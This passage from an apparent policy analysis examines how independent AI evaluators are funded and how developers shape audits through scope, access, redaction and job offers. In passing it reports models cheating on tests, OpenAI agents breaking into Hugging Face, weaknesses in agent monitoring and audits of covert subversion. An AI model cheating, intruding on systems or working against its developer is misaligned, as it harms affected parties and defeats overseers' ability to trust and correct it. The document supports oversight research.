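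The incentive is real, but it is indirect and much weaker than a client's threat to hire another auditor. Bak-Coleman does not allege that a donor changed a particular finding, and says the concern is whether the public can trust the structure, not anyone's intentions. METR has criticized Anthropic, which is slight evidence that donors who invested in Anthropic do not control what METR publishes. One critical review can't settle the matter, because readers never see the investigations that an evaluator chose not to start.

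Better disclosure would help and would cost very little. METR names its main supporters but not the amounts they gave, so readers cannot tell whether one of them supplies 5% or 50% of its budget. Epoch lists each gift of $70,000 or more with its date. If other evaluators did the same and also asked large donors to declare their holdings in AI companies, readers could resolve much of the argument over who has a stake by checking the facts.

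Philanthropy may soon depend even more on AI companies. The Next Web reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy between them. Giving away 10% a year would provide $37 billion, or $18.5 billion if share prices halved. The Next Web warns that such a fall would shrink the money for auditing AI just as the case for auditing grew stronger. The warning about money is sound, but it is less certain that the case for auditing would grow stronger, because a crash would probably slow AI development too.

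### Government budgets, and who should do the work

A government can employ its own evaluators, and no developer can cut their pay. In 2023 the UK put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI. In 2024 the US Congress approved up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These sums are out of date and cover different periods, but the US sum is much smaller even though most of the leading developers are American.

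Governments can also fund private evaluators, as AISI does with METR. Either way, officials choose who examines a model, although they may still need the developer's permission to test it before release.

The obvious danger of government funding is political dependence. One budget vote or change of minister can shrink an institute, and a government that wants its own country's companies to win, and may be one of their larger customers, may not welcome bad news about them. Government institutes also pay less than developers, and Berger says that the UK and US institutes have struggled to keep their staff. A budget set by law for several years would reduce the political risk, but it would not close the pay gap.

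Whether governments should do the audits themselves is separate from whether they should pay for them. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied nine auditing systems, mostly American, in fields ranging from nuclear cybersecurity to company accounts. They identify four main types of auditor: public bodies, outside auditors appointed by a public body, auditors chosen by the company, and the company's own staff. They propose three steps for choosing among these types.

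The first step is to ask how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical when the risk is severe or poorly understood, when claims are hard to verify, and when the auditor has to see sensitive information. Stein and colleagues would let companies choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. The second step is to ask who has the necessary skills and access, or could build them efficiently, given how many audits there will be. The third is to match those needs to a type of auditor.

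In nuclear cybersecurity, where a failure could be catastrophic, public bodies judge the evidence themselves. Private parties do most of the checking for radio devices, because there are far too many for an agency to handle and a faulty one does relatively little harm.

Advanced AI models look more like nuclear plants by this standard, because there are few developers, the risks are uncertain, and a detailed record of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help an attacker. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests that require more access than an ordinary user has. They would leave governance and security audits, and simpler black-box tests, largely to private auditors under public oversight.

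That could take hundreds of public employees, many of them technical, in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses medical devices directly, specialists make up more than 70% of auditing teams. At AVERI's planned cost per person, 200 people would cost about $93 million a year. Government salaries might be lower, but AVERI's costs don't include large-scale testing.

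Stein and colleagues call their staffing figures rough and say they did not measure how well any of the nine systems works. Their cases therefore show that governments tend to conduct critical audits themselves, but not that government audits are better.

Supporters of private auditors usually argue that they are quicker to hire and adapt. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a market of government-licensed private auditors, the approach in the draft federal law. Fathom has spent two years developing that approach, so it isn't neutral. Yet it concedes that competition suits voluntary checks better than mandatory ones, and it wants checks for catastrophic risk to be mandatory. Its position is therefore closer to that of Stein and colleagues than the public-versus-private label suggests.

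Governments could also help prepare the tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* lists four options: the government writes the tests itself, works with a contractor, gives grants to outside organisations, or leaves the work to the developers. The second and third options combine public money with private expertise. A public body could do the same for the audit itself by appointing and paying private auditors, though Stein and colleagues warn that many publicly appointed auditors also sell consulting services.

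### Making developers pay without letting them choose

A levy is a charge that developers must pay by law, while a pooled fund collects voluntary contributions from them. Either can be set up so that the developers who pay don't choose the auditor.

No government appears to charge a levy for audits of general-purpose models yet. Gujarat has a similar arrangement for pollution audits, in which factories pay a fixed amount and software assigns the auditor. The EU's Digital Services Act makes large online platforms pay a yearly fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income, but that money covers the European Commission's supervision, not the audits. A charge on net income also raises nothing from a developer that makes a loss, however dangerous its models are.

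The most detailed plan for a pooled fund avoids that problem by basing contributions on investment instead. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose an AI Assessment Fund to which the top companies might give 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that each company would give $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Five companies would supply roughly $50 million to $250 million a year, enough for 200 evaluators at AVERI's rate unless most of the five were near the bottom of the range. The fund would grow automatically as the companies' capital spending rose.

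The fund, not the companies, would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and would decide who qualifies as an assessor and which methods assessors may use. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could make the first contribution, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund.

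Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes the forum as an "industry non-profit" that draws on its members' expertise, so the companies under audit would help create the body that picks their auditors. No single company could reward a lenient assessor, but all of them might prefer a lenient fund. They could also stop contributing. To address this, Koivula and Tlaie propose independent management, and they note that the Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, originally ran the AI Safety Fund. Independent management works only if the founding companies can't replace the managers or cut the money later.

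Capital spending is also an awkward base for a levy. A developer that rents its computing from a cloud company may own few data centres and so pay little, while the cloud company might pay the levy on machines that other developers use. A levy on all spending to train and run models, whether on rented or owned computers, would be harder to avoid.

Joint industry programmes already exist, but they serve a different purpose. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced one that aims to build a shared way to evaluate how reliable AI systems are. It is backed by a coalition that includes Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the accounting firm KPMG. The programme shows that companies can cooperate on measurement, which is less threatening to them than giving up the choice of auditor.

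Developers disagree about whether they should choose their own auditors. According to Fathom, Anthropic has called for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI's plan would have developers hire their own auditors. For now, Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

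The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still come entirely from companies or from assessors that companies select. It proposes one clearinghouse to handle accreditation, funding and independence. This would make it easier for an evaluator to get work, but the clearinghouse could also end an evaluator's career by withdrawing accreditation and funding together. It would be safer for separate bodies to control accreditation and funding.

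### An evaluator with $20 million a year

Suppose an evaluator's $20 million budget comes from five developers who each pay $4 million. If one stops paying after a critical report, the evaluator loses a fifth of its income. At AVERI's planned cost per person, it could employ about 43 people before the loss and 34 afterwards.

An evaluator has a financial reason to soften a harsh report even if the developer makes no threat. If the evaluator thinks the report would raise the chance of losing a client that pays $4 million a year by 25 percentage points, publishing it has an expected cost of $1 million a year. Clients are also unlikely to pay equal amounts. If one of five developers pays $12 million and the others pay $2 million each, losing the largest client would cost the evaluator 60% of its budget, so it would have most reason to be gentle with the developer that gives it the most work.

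Now suppose a law makes each developer pay $4 million into a public fund, which gives the evaluator the same $20 million and decides which developers it audits. A developer can complain about the critical report, but it still has to pay and cannot choose another evaluator, so the evaluator loses no funding.

Under the levy, the evaluator depends on one body for its income instead of five clients. If that body cuts the levy in half, the evaluator loses $10 million. Under the fee system, at least three of the five equal clients would have to leave before it lost that much. Developers would also have a strong reason to lobby the body that sets the levy, and they could do so together.

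The law could set the levy's formula so that nobody could quietly lower the levy after an embarrassing audit. It could also guarantee several years of funding and require published reasons for removing an evaluator. If one developer stopped training advanced models, the formula could raise the other four developers' shares to $5 million each. Savings would help under either system. With $10 million in reserve, an evaluator that lost one $4 million client could keep all its staff for two and a half years while it looked for other income.

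### Insurers, investors and customers

Insurers have a better reason than most to want an honest audit, because they may have to pay if the auditor misses something. Koivula and Tlaie trace TÜV, the German inspection organisations, to the 1865 explosion of a brewery's steam boiler. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, and TÜV now inspects cars and certifies medical devices.

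An AI insurer could require an audit before selling a policy, or charge less to companies that have one. If a developer pays $50 million a year in premiums and a good audit cuts them by 10%, the developer saves $5 million, more than the $2 million the audit costs. The developer might still hire the auditor, but the insurer could insist on choosing the auditor from an approved list. Kahn reports that the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, has donated to AVERI and is writing its own standards. Brundage explained that the company values auditing as a way to check compliance with those standards.

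An insurer cares only about losses it has agreed to cover. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount from a $500 million accident as from a $50 billion one. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI failures could affect much of the world at once, which makes them harder to insure than boiler explosions. Insurance therefore suits common, limited harms better than catastrophes. Koivula and Tlaie also want clearer liability laws, because a developer that can't be held responsible for damage has little reason to buy insurance against it.

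Investors can make an audit a condition of funding. Kahn suggests that a developer that sells shares to the public without an outside audit could face lawsuits if an undisclosed problem later causes the share price to fall. That risk gives investors a reason to want the truth before they buy, but once they own shares, they may prefer that bad news not come out until they sell. Investors' interests may also have biased some of the credit ratings they paid for.

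Large customers, unlike donors, can refuse to buy a model that has not been audited. A bank that plans to run its payments on a model could demand an audit, name acceptable auditors and share the cost with other banks. The demand seems real, since MLCommons calls verification of reliability the central barrier to companies' adoption of AI. But the bank mostly wants to know whether the model will work for its own purposes, and has less interest in whether it could help someone attack a power grid. A small customer, such as a clinic, may have no bargaining power at all.

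### How the sources compare

In the table, independence means independence from the audited developer, and each rating assumes the arrangement that is usual or proposed for that source.

| Source | Independence | Scale | Stability | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct developer fees | Low, because the developer chooses and can leave | High, since it grows with demand | Low for an evaluator with few clients | High, as fees can support competitive pay |
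| Free computing credits | Moderate, because nobody's salary depends on them but the developer controls the supply | High for tests, but no help with wages | Low unless a contract or law fixes the amount | No direct effect |
| Philanthropy | Fairly high, but weaker if donors hold stakes in developers | Moderate, with grants in the tens of millions of dollars | Moderate; depends on a few donors and perhaps on AI share prices | High so far, though pay limits recruitment |
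| Government budgets | High, unless the government wants the developer to succeed | Potentially high | Varies with elections and budgets | Strong at first, but hard to retain |
| Compulsory levy with assigned auditors | High, if developers cannot influence the levy or the assignments | High | High if the law fixes the formula | Depends on who qualifies as an auditor |
| Pooled industry fund | Moderate; higher if outsiders run it | High, at $10 million to $50 million per large company | Moderate, because companies may stop contributing | High, with help from industry |
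| Insurers, investors and large customers | Moderate to high, but they care mainly about their own losses | Small now, could grow quickly | Moderate; follows the market | Strong on ordinary business risks, weaker on catastrophic ones |

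## How else can a developer influence an audit, and which rules limit it?

A developer can influence an audit without paying for it by limiting what the auditor sees or publishes, deciding whether to invite the auditor back, or offering the auditor's staff jobs. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both let evaluators work inside their companies, on terms that show how this happens. Most of the rules meant to limit such influence only require someone to disclose it, so the developer can still exert it.

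### The promise of "employee-like access"

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access inside the company, and to give them the same access as employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by promising the same at OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face about two months earlier.

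An ordinary evaluator receives only the models and documents the developer has agreed to share. An employee can also read internal discussions and ask colleagues about anything odd. An outsider with the same access might find a problem that nobody thought to list in a contract. At the end of September, Apollo Research welcomed the companies' pledges in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that the pledges "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on real decisions.

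METR was already working inside Anthropic when the company made its pledge. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

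OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their subjects and terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment has preliminary agreement |
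| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings |

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is generous, at least in labour. Six people for four months comes to about 100 person-weeks if they all work full time, compared with about 28 for METR's team at Anthropic.

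The access is narrower than Altman's promise implied. Transluce has an incentive to present its own agreement favourably, yet it says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz calls the four organisations good choices and credits OpenAI for acting when nobody forced it to, but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its part of the White House accord and did not mention the stronger pledge from September.

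OpenAI defends this as a beginning. A spokesperson told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expects to "deepen these relationships over time." Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both statements may be true, and starting with a pilot is sensible. But the critics are right about the broken promise, at least for now, because an evaluator who needs permission to see each kind of record does not have an employee's access.

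Goodfire's agreement is the furthest from an audit, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. If Goodfire's findings help OpenAI's researchers fix a model, everyone who uses it benefits, but the public should not count the work as an independent check.

### Who decides what the evaluator sees?

A developer can influence an audit by changing its scope. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment.

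METR had not reached any conclusion, so Anthropic wasn't reacting to a bad result. But a company presumably has a good idea of how it uses its own computers and can guess what an outsider would find. The public knows about the cancelled check only because METR disclosed it.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce may request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

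Publishing the refusals gives OpenAI a reason to grant reasonable requests, since a long list of refusals would be embarrassing. But the list can include only what Transluce knew to ask for. Six weeks is also a short time to discover that a record exists, request it, appeal a refusal and study the record.

The appeal committee may not be independent enough of the company. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* counts only two people on the Foundation's 11-member board who do not also sit on the company's board, so the committee's independence depends heavily on which directors serve on it. Even a fully independent committee would be part of the organisation that controls OpenAI, and these terms give an evaluator no way to appeal to a regulator or court.

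Apollo sets an audit's scope by first stating the developer's safety claims, then trying to verify or refute them. Its pilot covers four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. This makes missing evidence easier to see. If Apollo cannot examine the records of internal use, for example, it has to report that it could not verify the third claim.

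The weakness is that the developer chooses which claims to make. It will not volunteer a claim that it expects to fail, and the audit will not list a claim as unverified if nobody made it. For instance, none of Apollo's four claims covers how OpenAI divides its computing power, the subject that disappeared from METR's work at Anthropic.

OpenAI's first agreements focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential ways that risks arise, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. Missing consequential risks is less of a concern here, because behaviour inside the company could matter a great deal. Neglecting the harms that most affect people is a direct concern,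 because even if all four evaluators did excellent work, they would learn little about how ChatGPT advises a patient or ranks a job applicant.

### What can employees tell an evaluator?

An evaluator needs to talk to the staff to learn what they left out of the documents, and OpenAI controls these conversations more tightly than it controls its documents.

OpenAI gives Apollo a list of pre-approved employees. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

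A short list of staff makes it likely that an evaluator will miss someone important. Suppose 30 of a company's 1,000 researchers know about a serious problem. An evaluator who drew 20 names at random would have about a 46% chance of reaching at least one of the 30. The chance could be much lower if the company picked the 20, even if it simply chose experienced staff who explain things well. Access to internal messages would help, because the evaluator could search for the problem without first finding the right person.

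Apollo also cannot publish information from an interview with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This rule has a fair purpose, because an employee may misremember or know only part of the story, and a published rumour could unjustly damage the company. But if an engineer told Apollo that nobody had checked a safety monitor's alerts for a week, Apollo would need either the records, which OpenAI controls, or a signed attestation from OpenAI. If it got neither, it could report that OpenAI had declined to attest to something, but confidentiality might stop it from saying what. Readers would then have trouble telling a serious omission from a minor disagreement over wording.

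#### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Employees also have to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about their contact with such evaluators. OpenAI and the researchers give very different accounts.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), reported that the company cited an internal investigation, called the matter a breach of trust, and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

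The researchers deny that their dealings with outsiders went beyond their jobs. According to the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026), Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI had lost trust in him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations." Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

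Koch and the two co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, side with the researchers. They argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. That would be damning if the researchers shared the kind of information OpenAI had promised to share and followed its procedures. OpenAI disputes at least that they followed its procedures, and it has not published evidence that would let an outsider decide. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for leaking secrets, even to an evaluator, but it could also use a broad confidentiality rule to punish someone for being candid.

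Whichever account is correct, other employees who have doubts about a safety test may now be less willing to mention them to Apollo or METR. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

OpenAI's list of approved employees could help a little, because the people on it at least have permission to talk. A better rule would require the company to tell every employee in writing what they may discuss with an evaluator, and would bar it from punishing anyone who stayed within those limits. The Illinois Act bans retaliation against whistleblowers, but answering an evaluator's routine question may not count as whistleblowing, because an engineer who does so has not necessarily reported any wrongdoing.

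### Who controls what the public reads?

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed in the assessment that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers mostly cannot check the reasoning behind them.

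In return, METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. If METR had lacked these rights, readers might have assumed they were seeing all the evidence.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This can serve safety as well as Anthropic's commercial interests, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the risk METR was studying. But Anthropic could give the same reason for removing information that was only embarrassing or useful to a competitor, and outsiders can't tell the difference.

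The Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued for a narrower exception. It says it wants evaluators to be as open as possible and withhold only sensitive details, such as data on weapons or cyberattacks and methods for breaking a model's safeguards. Under that approach, Anthropic would have had to show why each estimate of its research progress was dangerous to publish. An evaluator could then challenge a redaction without having to argue about trade secrets.

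Redaction can change what readers learn from a report, as two versions of Anthropic's own August risk report show. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

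The public wording, though not false, was more reassuring than the private version. Only someone with access to both could have pointed this out, which is a good argument for embedding evaluators despite the redactions.

Evaluators have also published unwelcome findings when the developer controlled publication. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR (2026) still reported detecting a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the same redaction rights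 over that review.

These cases show that a right to redact does not always suppress criticism. They can't show how often it does, because a suppressed finding would never become public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that several interesting details supporting its key claims were removed without leading METR to qualify its redaction statement or note the removal in the text. A report can therefore state that redactions did not affect its main findings even when the developer removed something of interest.

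Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not for the removal of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its conditions and limitations publicly "meta-transparency", and treats it as essential. The limit on redactions is useful, but it is hard to prove why a company asked for one. An unfavourable finding about a secret system is also confidential, so OpenAI would nearly always have an acceptable reason to ask for its removal.

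Transluce faces a firmer restriction. It can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. Public findings would add the most for these models because outsiders have no way to test them. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so someone with authority should see a serious problem even if the public doesn't. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the complete audit report goes to the European Commission. A similar rule for embedded evaluators would let someone outside the company read the unredacted findings and judge whether the redactions were honest.

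### Will the developer invite the evaluator back?

An evaluator's need for future access can affect an audit even if the developer makes no threat. An evaluator that specialises in the most advanced models can work with only a handful of developers, and any of them can refuse access.

METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had influenced the design of the process and smaller decisions. For example, it offered companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them drop out without an announcement, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In November, according to Bot Mutiny, METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

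Transluce's agreement with OpenAI creates the same pressure. The two organisations intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report around the time OpenAI decides how much access to give it for the second. Good researchers can resist that pressure, but the two organisations could have reduced it by agreeing the second contract in advance.

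Some evidence suggests that developers invite critics back. After a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system the company used to monitor its internal agents. METR had also published the finding about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. OpenAI still signed a new agreement with METR. In May, METR judged Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate, and three months later METR staff began working at Anthropic.

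However, both developers were under intense public scrutiny at the time, and dropping a well-known critic would have looked terrible. A small evaluator with no public profile has less protection, because no one might notice if a developer left it out of the next system card.

Disclosure does little about this problem because there may be nothing specific to disclose. METR can tell readers that it wants future access, but most could already guess that. Only changing who chooses the evaluator would help in the long run. If a regulator assigned evaluators to developers, as Gujarat does for factories, an evaluator would not lose its next assignment by publishing a critical report. A contract for several years would help for a while, but the pressure would return as renewal approached.

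### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. It covers independence, access and transparency, and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR has used the standard, but its staff also contributed to it (METR, 2025), so METR is partly assessing itself against its own rules. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

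*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes and criticises the clauses on conflicts of interest, which work in two ways.

Section 2.2 sets the condition that the "system provider", which for a general-purpose model is the developer, must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. If OpenAI owned most of an evaluation company, that company could not meet this condition when testing OpenAI's models. The clause does not cover control over the report, so a developer can redact most of the evidence without having this kind of control over the evaluator.

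Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest that are relevant to the evaluation, and the checklist contains specific questions about them. Item 3 covers equity stakes held by a competitor of the developer. Item 5 covers whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or one of its direct competitors. Readers would learn of a problem from a "yes", but the clause does not require the evaluator to remove anyone from the team.

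The Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators goes beyond disclosure and calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer. Apollo could fail to meet that condition if OpenAI became a customer for its monitoring software.

### AEF-1 and the job offer

A conflict of interest over employment arose in METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic discussed a job with one member of METR's team and made an offer, which that person declined. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the same conflict reviewed that person's work.

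On the AEF-1 checklist, METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. This was accurate, because talking to a company about a job is different from working there. Bak-Coleman objects that the question doesn't cover an obvious conflict, since a person who hopes to join a company has a reason to please it. It also omits people who have recently left a developer or finished consulting for one. Bak-Coleman gives an example of each from published evaluations, including a former OpenAI employee who worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI.

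AEF-1's general clause worked better than its checklist. The clause, in Section 2.4, asks for all relevant potential conflicts, and METR disclosed the job talks even though no checklist item named them. A less careful evaluator could have answered every checklist question truthfully without mentioning the talks, and a reader who saw only the completed checklist would have seen no conflict.

The colleague's review was a reasonable safeguard, although a reviewer can't easily detect what an evaluator failed to look for. It is also hard to say which way the job discussions would have biased the result, because a finding that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast might please investors and alarm regulators. The evaluator turned the job down, which makes a serious bias less likely, but METR could not have counted on that when the work began.

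Bak-Coleman raises several other objections:

- Section 2.2 does not bar control by a competitor. In principle OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed the stake.
- The checklist is lenient about family and friends. In an invented example, an evaluator gives shares in a developer to a sister who still works there, and no specific question would reveal it.
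- The standard cannot deal with future access.
- Donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Goodfire, which now works inside OpenAI, is a real example of a tie to a competitor, because Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement. The investment does not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire. OpenAI may also have had a tie to Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A possible takeover can tempt a company in the same way that a job offer can tempt a researcher.

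After Bak-Coleman's first essay on the subject, people involved in the Forum replied by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman was unimpressed by the document, which is roughly 19 pages long, while medical journal editors use a policy of about a page. Bak-Coleman also noted that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI and that it ignores a large literature on conflicts of interest.

The gaps are real, but most would be easy to close by adding a few questions. Bak-Coleman's description of the evaluations as "clearly captured" goes further than the evidence. A captured auditor serves the developer's interests, but METR has repeatedly published conclusions that the developers would probably have preferred to avoid. The examples show that AEF-1 could let a conflicted evaluator appear independent, but not that any finding was wrong.

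### Rules from other fields

Medicine, accounting and environmental regulation have dealt with these problems for longer. Their rules would each close a different gap:

| Rule | Existing example | Effect on AI evaluators | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose recent ties | The journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months | A researcher who left a developer three years ago would have to say so | Does not by itself cover talks about a future job |
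| Limit the role of people with ties | US heart associations let a panel member discuss a recommendation but not vote on it | A conflicted evaluator could explain the data but not decide the conclusion | The person can still influence colleagues |
| Delay moves to the audited company | New York's bill A. 11636 | Would make an immediate job offer worthless | Could discourage people from becoming evaluators |
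| Ban the sale of other services | The EU's Digital Services Act, for 12 months before and after an audit | An evaluator could not also sell the developer related software | Unpaid joint research can create ties too |
| Rotate auditors | At most ten years under the Digital Services Act and three in Gujarat | Would interrupt a close relationship | Few evaluators are qualified to take over |
| Assign the auditor | Gujarat's pollution audits | Criticism would not cost the evaluator its next job | The developer may still restrict access |
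| Inspect the auditors | The US board created after Enron | Someone could check the evidence behind a redacted report | The inspector needs access as well |

The strictest of these rules could leave nobody to do the audits. People who know how to examine an advanced model have often worked for a company that trains one, so a ban on anyone with a tie in the previous four years would exclude many of the best candidates. The heart associations' rule looks like a good compromise. According to Bak-Coleman, the rule also counts ties to companies whose products compete with the one under discussion, which would cover Anthropic's investment in Goodfire.

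Under such a rule, METR's job candidate could have analysed Anthropic's data while other people decided how fast the company was progressing. That would have been stricter than a colleague's review, with little disruption to the project. The rule would be harder to apply in a team of two or three, where everyone's work shapes the conclusion.

Waiting periods are beginning to appear in AI evaluation. OpenAI includes "cool off periods" among the protocols for its embedded assessments. A one-month wait would hardly change anyone's plans, but a two-year ban would be expensive for an evaluator whose skills are in demand at only a few companies. An evaluator might reasonably ask to be paid for accepting such a ban.

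Rules about individuals also do not prevent a developer from making redactions or cancelling checks. Assigned auditors and inspections would do more, because they take decisions away from the developer. They would require a public body with a legal right of access to developers, and the US does not yet have one for general-purpose models. Until it does, a contract can achieve part of the same effect, for example by letting an outsider whom both parties accept read the full evidence and rule on disputed redactions.

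### Testing without an invitation

Researchers who never ask a developer for access don't have a contract that it can end, and they don't have to negotiate redactions with it. Outsiders have already revealed incidents that OpenAI had not announced. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had made the breach public, and Koch reports that OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators discovered it. Transluce says it will continue its public research and incident investigations alongside the embedded work.

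The developer can still close these researchers' accounts for breaking its terms of use, or threaten to sue them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that developers run broad programmes for reporting flaws and offer a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers who follow agreed rules from legal action. The EU code of practice includes a version of this safe harbour, in which signatories promise not to retaliate.

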